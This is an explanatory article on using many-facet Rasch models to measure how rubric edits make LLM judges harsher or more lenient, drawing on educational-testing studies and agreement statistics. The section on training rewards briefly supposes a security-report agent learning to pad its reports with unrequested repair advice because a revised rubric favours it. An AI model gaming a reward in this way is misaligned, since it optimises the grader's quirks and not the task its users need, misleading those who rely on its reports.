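# Can many-facet Rasch models detect how rubric revisions shift LLM judges?

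## What is rater severity, and why does it matter when a language model grades with a rubric?

Rater severity is an examiner's tendency to give lower scores than other examiners give to work of the same quality. Researchers in educational testing have long studied it because a student's mark on an essay or oral examination depends partly on who marks it. The same concern now applies to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which grade student essays, news summaries, medical conversations and the output of other language models. They follow a rubric, a set of written instructions that people often revise, and a revision can make the model a harsher or more lenient grader without anyone intending it.

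Suppose a company has a software agent that inspects customers' cloud accounts and reports on their security weaknesses. A language model grades each report as pass or fail. To check the grader, security analysts have labelled 40 reports, 24 of them good and 16 flawed. The grader agrees with the analysts on 34 of the 40, or 85 per cent. It wrongly fails one good report and wrongly passes five flawed ones, so it fails 12 in all. The team then revises the criterion "The report describes each weakness clearly" by adding "and explains how to fix it". When the team grades the same 40 reports again, agreement is still 85 per cent, but the grader now fails 20 reports. Four more good reports fail because they contain no repair advice, which the task never asked for. Four flawed reports that used to pass now fail for the same reason, whatever else was wrong with them. Agreement stays the same because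 the grader makes four new mistakes and corrects four old ones. By the analysts' labels 16 reports should fail, so the grader has gone from failing four too few to failing four too many.

The numbers are invented, but the clause is plausible. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) built a test task of this kind and had a language model write grading questions for it. One of them was "does the report recommend disabling anonymous access?", though the task did not call for recommendations.

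### LLM judges and their rubrics

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade answers. An "answer" here is anything the judge grades, such as an essay, a summary, a report or another model's reply. The judge receives the rubric and the answer, usually with the original task or source material, and gives a verdict, often after writing a short rationale.

The judge gives its verdict in one of three formats. The first is an ordered score. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, the judge rates a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The second is a checklist of yes/no questions, with a rule that turns the answers into a pass or a fail. A common, strict rule requires a Yes to every question, so adding a question can never raise the pass rate if the other answers stay the same. The third is a comparison, in which the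 judge chooses the better of two responses to the same task.

A rubric lists the criteria for a good answer, and often adds guidance on hard cases and a few graded examples. Google's *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, a course module for web developers, gives a complete rubric for judging advertising mottos. It has three criteria (relevance to the business, appeal to the audience, and consistency of tone), four instructions about awkward cases, and two worked examples. A separate instruction tells the judge to act as a senior brand strategist and a "strict content moderator". Any of this wording might affect the verdicts, so a rubric version here means one exact wording of the grading instructions. Even removing the word "strict" creates a new version.

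Teams revise rubrics for several reasons. Some criteria are vague. To find these, Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, split the rubric into small clauses, give the same answers to a panel of five judges, and identify the clauses on which the judges' verdicts differ most. A language model then rewrites only those clauses. Other rubrics reject good work. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a benchmark whose grading penalised "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", and advises teams to revise an evaluation that penalises valid solutions. Teams also revise rubrics when nothing in particular is wrong. Asking a model to review the rubric for gaps and ambiguities takes little effort and, as Asgari and colleagues remark, feels like diligence, so teams run the review in a loop.

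Teams usually approve a judge based on its agreement with human labels. Google's *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* describes the full routine. The team labels 30 to 50 answers by hand, runs the judge on them and compares the percentage of matching labels with a target, for example 85 per cent. If the judge misses the target, the team reads its rationales, edits the prompt and tries again until the judge reaches it. Further tests follow, including one on 20 labelled answers that were not used in the editing, which is also scored by the percentage of matching labels. The flowchart in hamel.dev's practitioner's guide, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, shows the same loop with a domain expert in place of the labelled set, and the prompt is refined until agreement is acceptable.

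A routine of this kind would have accepted the edit in the security example, since agreement was at the target before and after. Asgari and colleagues try out a rule that would have rejected it. The rule, based on regression tests in software engineering, accepts a revision only if the number of good reports that pass and the number of flawed reports that fail each drop by fewer than two on the labelled set. In the example, the number of good reports that pass drops from 23 to 19. Counting the two kinds of mistake separately already reveals some of what a single agreement statistic misses.

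### Severity is not random error

Doctors who examine other doctors call strict examiners hawks and lenient ones doves. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, studied a British clinical examination in which two examiners watch the same candidate with the same patient and mark independently. Because both examiners see the same encounter, if one keeps giving the lower mark, the difference comes from the examiners and not the candidates.

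Even a small difference of this kind can matter. Each candidate in that examination received fourteen marks, each from 1 (clear fail) to 4 (clear pass), and needed a total of 41. A candidate with a "pass" (3) on every mark scores 42. If a hawk gives a "fail" (2) for two of those marks instead, the total is 40 and the candidate fails the examination on a performance that other examiners would have passed.

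Rater severity is a systematic effect, which Thomas Eckes, in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), defines as ratings that are "consistently either too harsh or too lenient" compared with other raters or established benchmark ratings. Examiners also make errors that have no constant direction. *Exploration of a possible relationship between examiner stringency and personality factors*, a pilot study of clinical assessments, calls the consistent tendency stringency or leniency and the more random remainder "rater error".

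LLM judges show both random error and differences in severity. A language model normally picks its words with some randomness, so the same judge may give the same answer a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next. Suppose five runs give an answer 3, 4, 3, 3 and 4, and five runs with another version of the rubric give it 2, 3, 2, 2 and 3. The scatter within each set is random error, which averages out over more runs. The one-point gap between the two averages is a difference in severity, and it will remain however many runs are added. Google recommends turning the randomness down to zero and checking that repeated runs give identical results, but a judge that is too harsh on every answer can still pass that test.

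Severity describes a pattern in a judge's scores relative to some point of comparison. A severe judge may well be more accurate than one that passes everything. For a rubric edit, the natural comparison is the same judge under the previous version. How to interpret severity also depends on what a high score means. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) have language models score social media comments for hatefulness. A severe rater in their sense tends to give lower scores, which makes it more tolerant of the comments.

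### Uniform and selective shifts

People who worry that a judge has "drifted" in some direction after a rubric edit may mean either of two things, and the rest of the subject depends on distinguishing them.

A uniform shift is a change in severity that is equal for all answers. McManus and colleagues liken an examination to a high jump. If the bar goes up by five centimetres, every jumper faces the same extra demand, but the result changes only for those who had been clearing it by less than five. In the same way, a uniform shift in severity changes verdicts mainly on borderline answers. An edit that adds "be rigorous; when in doubt, give the lower score" might work this way, but that has to be measured rather than inferred from the wording.

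A selective shift is a change whose size or direction depends on the kind or quality of the answer. The edit in the security example is selective because it lowers scores for reports without repair advice and should not affect reports that already contain it. Google's motto rubric has an instruction to pass any motto that fits an "offensive" or "aggressive" brand, however inappropriate the motto is. Adding that instruction would make mottos for a bodybuilding gym more likely to pass but would not affect mottos for a bank. A selective shift can also depend on quality, for instance if a new wording lowers the scores of weak answers and raises those of strong ones.

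Human raters have the same two problems. Eckes's *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, a study of a German language test, looks at each rater's overall severity and, separately, at whether raters are unusually hard or easy on particular examinees, criteria or tasks. Sachdeva and Boudol similarly examine whether a language model's severity as a rater changes with the social group that a comment targets.

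Uniform and selective shifts need different remedies. A team that finds a uniform shift can move the pass mark, or decide that the stricter standard was the right one. No single correction undoes a selective shift, because an adjustment that suits one kind of answer is wrong for another, so the team has to find the clause responsible. Selective shifts are also easier to miss. If a revised rubric lowers scores for long answers and raises them by the same amount for short ones, the average score may not change.

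### Which uses of the scores a shift affects

*RealMath-Eval* (2026) distinguishes collecting preferences, where a judge compares two answers, from tasks that require calibrated absolute judgments, such as rubric-based grading, feedback to students and some forms of reward for training. Severity matters mainly for absolute judgments, because a uniform shift in severity affects both answers in a comparison equally and cancels out. A shift that affects some answers more than others does not cancel out. For example, a rubric edit that favours long answers will favour the longer of the two.

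Changes in severity affect pass marks most. For school writing, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) lists four uses in which fairness to learners depends on severity as well as the rank order of the essays: placement, feedback, pass/fail thresholds and dashboards that follow learners over time. On a dashboard, a harsher rubric version introduced in March looks like a decline in the class's work that month. Software teams face the same problem. Anthropic advises keeping a set of tasks that a system already handles, with a pass rate near 100 per cent, so that any decline signals that something has broken, but after a rubric edit the decline may come from a change in the grader.

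When the same version grades every model on a benchmark, a uniform shift in severity preserves the order of individual answers, apart from ties at the top and bottom of the scale, but it can change which model has the higher pass rate. Suppose one model gives ten answers that all barely pass, and another gives six excellent answers and four poor ones. The first model leads by ten passes to six, but if the bar rises slightly, it has no passes and the second still has six. If a benchmark keeps old scores from an earlier version beside new ones, even a comparison of average scores mixes the quality of the models with the severity of the versions.

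Rubric scores have their longest-lasting effects when they are used for training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and is adjusted to get higher rewards. *Open Rubric System* (2026) belongs to a line of work that derives those rewards from rubrics. If training uses only the relative scores of answers to the same task, lowering every score by the same amount makes no difference. With pass/fail rewards, greater severity can matter a great deal, because the model has nothing to learn from if the rubric is so strict that every attempt fails. A selective shift is worse and harder to notice, because the model learns whatever the edit favours. The security agent, for example, would start filling its reports with unrequested repair advice.

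### The question

A month after the edit, the company with the security reports might find that more of its customers' reports are failing. The agent may have got worse. The company that hosts the judge may have replaced the model without changing its name, which Sunkavalli notes is possible with several commercial services. Or the edit may have raised the standard for everything or penalised one kind of report.

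Educational testing uses the many-facet Rasch model to separate causes like these. The model estimates the quality of the work, the difficulty of each criterion and the severity of each rater on one common scale. Applying it to LLM judges seems natural. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) states the established view in testing that an automated rater is another rater whose agreement, severity and fairness its users must demonstrate.

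Many-facet Rasch models, however, were developed for human raters. A human examiner's severity may change over the years, but we can still treat it as a trait of that examiner and expect some of it to remain when the marking scheme changes. It is less clear how much of an LLM judge's severity carries over from one prompt to the next. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) treat a prompt with reordered rubric items or a different framing as in effect a new measuring instrument, which needs its own examination before use. If they are right, revising the rubric may replace the rater rather than act on one with a settled severity. It is therefore unclear whether many-facet Rasch models can isolate the effect of a revision when the judge's severity depends on its prompt.

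## How does the many-facet Rasch model measure a rater's severity and its drift?

The many-facet Rasch model predicts the chance of each possible score from the quality of the answer minus whatever makes a high score harder to get, such as a demanding criterion or a harsh rater. John Linacre of the University of Chicago gave the first full account of it in 1989, building on a model for tests with right and wrong answers that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch had published in 1960. Linacre's model is easiest to understand as Rasch's model with two additions.

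### From right and wrong answers to raters

Rasch's model has only two ingredients, the ability of the person taking the test and the difficulty of the question. If P is the probability of a right answer, then

log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − δ

where θ is the person's ability, δ is the question's difficulty and log is the natural logarithm. The fraction P / (1 − P) is the odds of success, and the unit of its logarithm is the logit. A person whose ability exactly matches the difficulty has even odds, or 0 logits. If ability exceeds difficulty by one logit, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 and the probability is 0.73. A second logit raises the probability to 0.88.

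Because the model subtracts a question's difficulty, δ, from each person's ability, the gap between two people's log-odds is the same on every question. Suppose two people have abilities of 1.5 and 0.5. On a question of difficulty 0, their log-odds are 1.5 and 0.5. On a question of difficulty 2, they are −0.5 and −1.5. The gap is one logit both times. We can therefore compare people who answered different questions, if the model is right. Thomas Eckes, in the Council of Europe chapter, treats this invariance as the main advantage of Rasch models, but says it holds only if the data fit the model well enough. The invariance is lost in models that relax the equation, for instance by letting some questions separate strong from weak candidates more sharply than others.

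Essays seldom get a plain right or wrong. For ordered scores, say from 0 to 3, the model describes each step up the scale separately:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − τ_k

Here P_k is the probability of score k, P_(k−1) is the probability of the score just below it, and δ is the difficulty of the criterion. The new term, τ_k, is the threshold between the two scores. When θ − δ equals τ_k, the two scores are equally likely. The analyst estimates the thresholds from the data, and they need not be evenly spaced. The step from "good" to "excellent" may be much harder than the step from "fair" to "good", even though each raises the score by one point.

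Linacre's own addition is a term for the rater:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

The term α is the rater's severity. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990) call this the facets model because answers, criteria and raters are each a facet of the data. Examination boards usually assign a θ to each candidate, but in grading essays or model outputs, each answer can have its own θ.

Suppose raters pass or fail answers on one criterion of difficulty 0. With two scores there is one threshold, which we can also set to 0. An answer of quality 1.0 then has log-odds of passing of 1.0 with a rater of severity 0, which is a probability of 0.73. With a rater of severity 0.8, the log-odds are 0.2 and the probability is 0.55. The table shows how the same 0.8-logit difference in severity changes the probability of passing for answers of other qualities.

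| Answer quality (θ) | Chance of a pass, severity 0 | Chance of a pass, severity 0.8 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The shift is uniform in logits, but in pass rates it is largest for borderline answers. The model can therefore attribute a drop of 20 percentage points on middling answers and 5 on excellent ones to a single difference in severity. An analyst who compared raw pass rates might instead conclude that the harsher rater was biased against middling answers.

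The same holds for longer scales. With scores from 0 to 3 and thresholds at −1.5, 0 and 1.5, the answer of quality 1.0 gets an average score of 2.09 from the first rater and 1.62 from the second. Its chance of getting the top score is 0.30 with the first rater and 0.12 with the second.

### Estimating severity

Nobody observes θ or α directly, so a computer program estimates them by finding the values that would make the scores in the data most probable. According to the documentation of Winsteps, a program for Rasch analysis, the common method estimates each element as the value at which its expected total score under the model equals its observed total.

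If two raters pass or fail the same 100 equally good answers, and the first passes 73 (log-odds of 0.99) while the second passes 55 (log-odds of 0.20), the second is 0.79 logits more severe. Real answers differ in quality, so the program starts with rough guesses for every answer, criterion and rater, compares expected with actual totals, and adjusts the guesses until the totals agree. It cannot place an answer that received the top score from everyone, because any sufficiently high θ would fit that result. In Eckes's data on a German writing test, nine candidates had the top level on every criterion and nine had the bottom one.

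The scores also don't determine where zero lies, because adding 1 to the quality of every answer and 1 to the severity of every rater leaves the predictions unchanged. The analyst has to choose an origin, and Eckes makes the usual choice of setting the raters' average severity to zero. A severity of 0.8 then means 0.8 logits harsher than the average of this panel. An analysis of one panel's scores therefore cannot show that the whole panel is too harsh. If all the raters became stricter, their average severity would still be zero by definition, and the candidates would appear weaker.

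Severity is also ambiguous when raters share no work. If one judge rates every candidate on the first task and another rates everyone on the second, a lower average on the second task could mean a harder task or a harsher judge. Linacre and colleagues describe this plan as tempting but useless for the purpose. A chain of shared answers, candidates or criteria must connect every rater to every other. In a simulation by Lange, five graders mark the essays of 10,000 students, and half of the students have two graders. All the students' essays help to estimate question difficulty, but the severity estimates depend entirely on the half with two graders.

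When each essay gets only one rating, the organisers can link the raters by having them all rate some of the same essays. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition*, did this for an American examination that secondary-school students take for university credit. Before marking began, a panel of experienced readers chose benchmark essays and agreed on their scores. All the readers then rated copies of these essays during the marking.

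In Linacre and colleagues' own example, judges rotated among candidates. A board that certifies histotechnologists, who prepare tissue for the microscope, had 15 judges rate 287 candidates on 15 tasks, from 0 to 3. The board split the tasks into three groups of five and, for each candidate, gave each group to a different judge, so only one judge rated each piece of work. The trio of judges changed from candidate to candidate. The model links the judges through the candidates they share, assuming that a candidate has the same ability in all three groups of tasks.

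The judges' severities ranged from +0.51 to −0.35 logits, each with a standard error of about 0.1, so the differences were well beyond chance. One candidate scored 25 out of 45 and another scored 33, yet the model gave them nearly equal measures, 0.43 and 0.41 logits, because the first had harsher judges. A pass mark of 30 on the raw scores would have failed only the first candidate.

These are extreme cases, and the correction is uncertain. A third candidate, also with 25 points, measured 0.62 logits below the first, but each estimate had a standard error of 0.27, so that gap could be chance. Across all 287 candidates, the rank correlation between raw totals and corrected measures was 0.976 (1 would mean an identical order). Well-trained judges and a good rotation had already removed most of the unfairness, and the model mattered for the few candidates near the pass mark who had drawn an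 unusually severe set of three judges.

The differences can be much larger. Among the 18 raters in Eckes's example, severity spanned 4.64 logits even after extensive training, almost a third of the span among the candidates. On the test's four-level scale, the harshest rater would score an average group of candidates 1.23 levels lower than the most lenient would. Raw averages are a poor guide to severity because they also depend on which essays a rater receives. Raters 10 and 14 gave nearly the same average score (3.48 and 3.45), but Rater 10 had received weaker essays, and the model places Rater 14 almost three logits higher in severity.

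### Do the scores fit the model?

A program will estimate a severity even for a rater who scores at random, so analysts also check how well each rater's scores match the model's predictions. They subtract the expected score from the actual score and divide by the standard deviation that the model predicts for that score, which gives a standardised residual, z. Squaring z removes its sign, and the squares average about 1 for a rater whose scores fit the model.

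Analysts take that average in two ways. Outfit is the plain average of the squares. Infit gives more weight to scores that the model predicts with less certainty, mostly those on borderline answers. Suppose a rater passes or fails ten answers. Nine are borderline, with a 50 per cent chance of a pass, and each contributes a squared residual of exactly 1 whatever the verdict. The tenth is excellent, with a 98 per cent chance of a pass, but the rater fails it, which gives a squared residual of 49. Outfit is then 5.8, while infit is only 1.4. A single very unexpected verdict can therefore raise outfit sharply, while infit responds more to many smaller surprises.

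Linacre suggests treating values between 0.5 and 1.5 as useful for measurement, though some researchers prefer a narrower range of about 0.7 to 1.3. High values mean that a rater is more erratic than the model expects. Low values mean that the ratings vary less than expected. The Council of Europe chapter says this may happen because a rater is overusing the middle of the scale, letting one impression influence the scores on every criterion, or consulting a colleague when their ratings are supposed to be independent. Constant harshness does not affect either statistic, because the expected scores already include the rater's α.

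Misfit can also come from the way a rater uses the scale. In the histotechnology data, the lenient judges gave more 3s and the severe ones more 2s than a single set of thresholds predicted. When Linacre and colleagues reran the analysis with separate thresholds for each judge, the fit values moved closer to 1 and the order of the candidates hardly changed. But the range of the judges' severities doubled, from 0.86 to 1.72 logits, and one judge moved from exactly average to 0.41 logits above it. The choice of model therefore had little effect on the correction of candidates' scores but a large effect on the severity estimates for individual judges, which are needed to measure how far a particular judge has moved.

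### Correcting human ratings of AI summaries

Researchers have begun to apply the method to evaluating language models, where people's ratings often serve as the standard. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied it to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected for an earlier study of summarisation, in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (2026). Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models trained in different ways, human writers, and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article.

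The raters did not agree especially well. On 371 summaries rated by at least two people, weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Most raters gave a lot of 7s, which by itself lowers kappa.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used a version of the model with separate thresholds for each rater to distinguish a harsh rater from one who avoids the ends of the scale. They found Raters 2, 6 and 8 consistently lenient and Raters 4, 10 and 12 mostly severe. Rater 10 also stayed unusually close to the middle of the scale. The severity finding is believable because Raters 4, 10 and 12 are also the ones whose raw scores do not cluster at 7.

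The correction also changed the ranking of the systems. By raw averages, T5, which was trained on example summaries, ranked highest among the language models, followed by another model trained on examples and then a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback. After the correction, that third model and a smaller one also trained on human feedback moved to the top, above T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the change to harsh raters, including Rater 10, who had scored the larger feedback-trained model.

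The new ranking of the systems is less certain than the rater profiles. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they handled. When a harsh rater does this, every system's average falls by a similar amount, so severity has little effect on the order of the systems.

A joint model with the system as another facet could not be estimated, so Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model for each of the 19 systems. Each model's scale has its own zero point, so comparing them requires the assumption that the panel was equally severe towards every system. However, the same rater's estimated severity varied from system to system. Only 371 summaries had two raters, about 20 per system, and these have to link all 15 raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish present the results as a proof of concept.

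### Is a human rater's severity fixed?

Correcting for a rater's severity makes sense only if that severity stays stable long enough to correct for. The language tester Tim McNamara, whom the Council of Europe chapter quotes, advised in 1996 that training should aim to make raters internally consistent, and that testers should otherwise accept "variability in stable rater characteristics as a fact of life". This advice applies only if those characteristics are in fact stable. The basic equation also treats severity as stable, because α does not vary over time, so a rater who was lenient on Monday and harsh on Friday gets one value in between.

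Analysts can test this assumption by adding time to the model. The simplest way is to divide the marking into periods and treat the period as another facet:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − λ_t − τ_k

The term λ_t is the extra severity of the whole panel in period t. It is the same for every rater, so it cannot show that only one rater's severity has changed. To measure that, the analyst adds an interaction term, λ_rt, which is the change in rater r's severity in period t beyond the change shared by the panel.

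If three raters have severities of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 on the first day and all three are 0.3 higher on the second, the time term is 0.3 and the interactions are zero. If instead only the middle rater changes, from 0 to 0.6, the time term is the average change of 0.2, which suggests that the panel has become a little harsher. The interactions are then +0.4 for the middle rater and −0.2 for the other two. Adding them to the time term gives the actual changes of 0.6 for the middle rater and zero for the others. A model with only the time term would be wrong about all three. In these equations, a rubric version could replace the period.

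Whether such a model can detect real changes depends on how many ratings each rater supplies. Eckes's most precisely measured rater had a standard error of 0.15 logits from 204 ratings. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of ratings, so it would take roughly 400 ratings in each of two periods for a change of 0.3 logits to reach twice its standard error. This assumes that the ratings are independent once the model has accounted for quality and severity. If they are not, the true uncertainty is larger.

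Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, tested the approach on simulated data, where they knew which raters had changed. Some simulated raters became harsher or more lenient over time, some changed how much they used the ends of the scale, and others became more or less accurate with practice or fatigue. The Rasch procedures detected the first two kinds of change well when the changes were moderate or large. Changes in accuracy were much harder to detect, and the procedures found them more than half the time only when the effect was very large. False alarms stayed near the expected rate throughout.

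*Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (Myford and Wolfe, 2009) analysed the marking of the 2002 Advanced Placement English Literature examination. As scoring progressed, some raters became significantly more or less accurate, and others changed how they used particular score categories. The model used in the study gives each rater a separate severity for each stage of the marking. *Formulation of Grade Response Multilevel DRIFT Model* notes that this model traces how a rater's severity changes but cannot identify the cause.

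Raters' severity is even less stable over years. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) follows a large group of raters who marked the writing paper of a national examination in English as a foreign language between 2002 and 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency both changed, and predicting them from one year to the next was difficult, although not impossible. Past data became less useful for prediction as raters joined and left the panel.

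Drift can also favour one group of candidates. *DRIFT happens, sometimes* examines five sittings of the same 12-station clinical examination and reports that candidates scored earlier seemed to gain an advantage, while drift neither helped nor harmed those scored later.

Changes in scoring severity had little effect on students' final results in one large study. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* found that mathematics scoring was fairly stable from one administration to the next, while the scoring of short answers in English became slightly harsher. Essay scoring became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. Together, these changes affected a student's final result by less than one point on scales that span more than 430 points. Measurement Inc. is a test-scoring company and has an interest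 in that conclusion, but the result is compatible with the other findings. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel in a total, and a final result depends on many items besides the essay.

Treating severity as fixed is therefore an approximation for human raters too. It works well enough within a short, supervised marking session but becomes less accurate over longer intervals. Human drift tends to be gradual, so a rater's severity one week is a fair guide to their severity the next, and some newer models include this dependence.

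### Re-scoring old papers

If a new year brings both new candidates and changes in rater severity, a fall in scores could come from either, and the time term cannot separate them even with more data of the same kind. Raters who return each year can link the two years only if their own severity has stayed the same, which is what is in doubt. Testing programmes solve this problem by having current raters rescore papers from the earlier year, whose quality cannot have changed. This practice is known as trend scoring.

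Suppose average log-odds fall by 0.5 between two years, and when the current raters re-score the old papers, their scores are 0.3 logits below the original ones. The essays are the same, so those 0.3 logits are a change in severity, and the remaining 0.2 is a real difference between the two groups of candidates. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* describes such an adjustment for a statewide test of reading and writing in the United States, with samples of about 1,200 students from the first year and 2,000 from the second. Re-scoring the first year's test made it possible to put the second year's results on the first year's scale.

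The National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tracks American school achievement over decades, checks its raters during scoring by having them rescore responses from an earlier assessment. The supervisor then compares the new and old scores with a simple test that needs no Rasch model. According to *t statistics*, part of the technical documentation from NCES, the government agency that runs the assessment, the supervisor divides the average difference between the new and old scores by its standard error. If the result is below −1.5 or above 1.5, the raters stop work until the trainer and the supervisor agree on a remedy, usually a discussion of sample responses or retraining.

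If scores on 100 old responses drop by an average of 0.1 points and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.05 and the result is −2, so scoring stops. The agency chose this range because it wanted the same limit for every item, regardless of how many responses are compared. With large samples, about 15 per cent of items would fail the test even if nothing had changed.

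Other programmes check individual raters instead of the whole panel. They mix responses that experts have scored into the ordinary workload and track how far each rater's scores differ from the experts'. According to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*, a programme may retrain or dismiss a rater who misses the required level, or have the work scored again. Programmes can also correct scores statistically afterwards, with a model such as Linacre's.

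The choice of old papers can also make re-scoring misleading. Programmes often select papers by their original score, for example an equal number at each level, so that rare scores get enough attention. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) shows that this can reverse the conclusion. In its deliberately extreme example, a paper is equally likely to get a 1 or a 2 the second time, whatever it got the first time. If half of the selected papers originally received a 1 and half a 2, the average stays the same. If nine in ten received a 2, the average falls by 0.4 and the new raters look harsh. If four in five received a 1, it rises by 0.3 and the same raters look lenient.

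The cause is random error in the first score. Some papers with high first scores were lucky, and these tend to score lower on a second reading, even with the same raters and the same standard. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, had already found that both the percentage of exact agreement and the usual t-statistic can mislead for this reason.

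Donoghue and Sgammato's remedy is to estimate how much the scores would have changed without drift. In the first year, a second rater scores some of the papers. The analyst takes the papers whose first score was, say, a 2, and compares the second scores given that year with the scores current raters give to papers with the same first score. Chance affects both sets of scores equally, so any difference between them is drift. The analyst repeats the comparison at each score level and combines the results. In simulations, the combined measures had good power to detect drift and a low rate of false alarms, while the ordinary analysis was not effective.

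The same problem arises when someone replaces an automated scoring engine with another, or with an improved version of itself, and checks the new one on papers chosen according to their old scores. Donoghue and Sgammato say that their results cover this case.

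## What do agreement statistics miss when a judge's standard moves?

Measures of agreement between two raters respond differently to a change in severity. Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, argued that treating agreement between raters as a single concept is imprecise and can mislead. Consensus statistics count how often two raters give the same score, and consistency statistics measure whether their scores rise and fall together. Measurement approaches, which include the many-facet Rasch model, estimate the raters' severity. Teams that validate LLM judges mostly use consensus and consistency statistics.

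### Adding a constant to every score

Accuracy, or exact agreement, is the share of answers to which the judge and the humans give the same score. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the judge's scores follow a straight line when plotted against the human scores. Its formula first subtracts each rater's average, so adding a constant to all of one rater's scores doesn't change it. Spearman's correlation does the same calculation on ranks, and Kendall's compares the number of pairs of answers that the two raters put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. Adding a constant doesn't change these either, because the answers stay in the same order.

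Cohen's kappa corrects exact agreement for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the two raters scored independently but each gave every score as often as they actually did. Ordinary kappa counts all disagreements equally, whatever their size. Quadratically weighted kappa, the usual choice for essay scores, weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

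Suppose humans score three answers 2, 3 and 4. The table compares a judge that gives the same scores with one that always scores a point lower and one that always scores a point higher.

| Statistic | Judge gives 2, 3, 4 | Judge gives 1, 2, 3 | Judge gives 3, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cohen's kappa | 1 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
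| Quadratically weighted kappa | 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The correlations do not show that anything has changed. The other statistics fall, but by the same amount for the harsh judge as for the lenient one.

The algebra of weighted kappa explains why. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, derived a simpler formula for it, which we can rearrange as

weighted κ = 2c / (s_h² + s_j² + d²)

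where c is the covariance of the human and judge scores, s_h² and s_j² are their variances, and d is the difference between the two averages. Adding a constant to the judge's scores changes only d, and squaring d removes its sign. If both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.8, weighted kappa is 0.80 when the averages match and 0.71 when they differ by half a point in either direction. It would also be 0.71 if the averages matched and the correlation fell to 0.71. A fall in weighted kappa may therefore mean that the judge has become harsher, more lenient or simply less accurate. An edit that makes a lenient judge harsher can even raise it.

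Real judges can change their scores a great deal without changing the ranking. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had language models compare chatbot answers on five criteria, such as correctness and style. Asking for the criteria one at a time rather than together changed the scores greatly but preserved the ranking of the chatbots. In Sunkavalli's study of essay grading, twelve judges' correlations with human scores ranged only from 0.47 to 0.56, although their average scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000.

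Scores near the ends of the scale have less room to move, so a uniform shift in logits changes them by fewer points than scores in the middle. The Pearson correlation may therefore change a little when severity changes, but too little to use it as a measure of severity.

### The same agreement from above and below

Suppose the human label is 3 for every answer in a validation set. Under the old rubric, the judge gives 30 per cent of the answers a 4 and the rest a 3. Under the new rubric, it gives 30 per cent a 2 and the rest a 3. Exact agreement is 70 per cent both times, but the average score has fallen from 3.3 to 2.7. Because the human labels do not vary, kappa and weighted kappa are zero under both rubrics and the correlations are undefined.

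The same result holds when the labels are not identical. Suppose the human scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the judge adds a point to a random 30 per cent of them under the old rubric and subtracts a point from a random 30 per cent under the new one. If every adjusted score stays within the scale, the correlation is 0.91 and weighted kappa is 0.87 under both rubrics. The judge's average score again falls by 0.6.

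When one Llama model replaced another in Sunkavalli's data, the average essay score went from 30 points above the human reference to 40 points below it, but weighted kappa was 0.38 for both models. In the study's other four model updates, agreement changed along with severity.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) point out in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* that the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations are the same number when verdicts are pass/fail, and that this number is also called phi or the Matthews correlation coefficient. With only two possible scores, converting them to ranks just relabels them. A team that reports several of these statistics therefore learns no more than it would from one.

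Kappa equals phi when the judge and the humans pass the same share of answers, and is closer to zero when the shares differ, so the gap between kappa and phi reflects how far apart the two pass rates are. But it doesn't show which pass rate is higher. In the security reports example, the analysts pass 60 per cent of the reports, and the edit moves the judge from 70 per cent to 50 per cent, which is from 10 points above the analysts to 10 points below.

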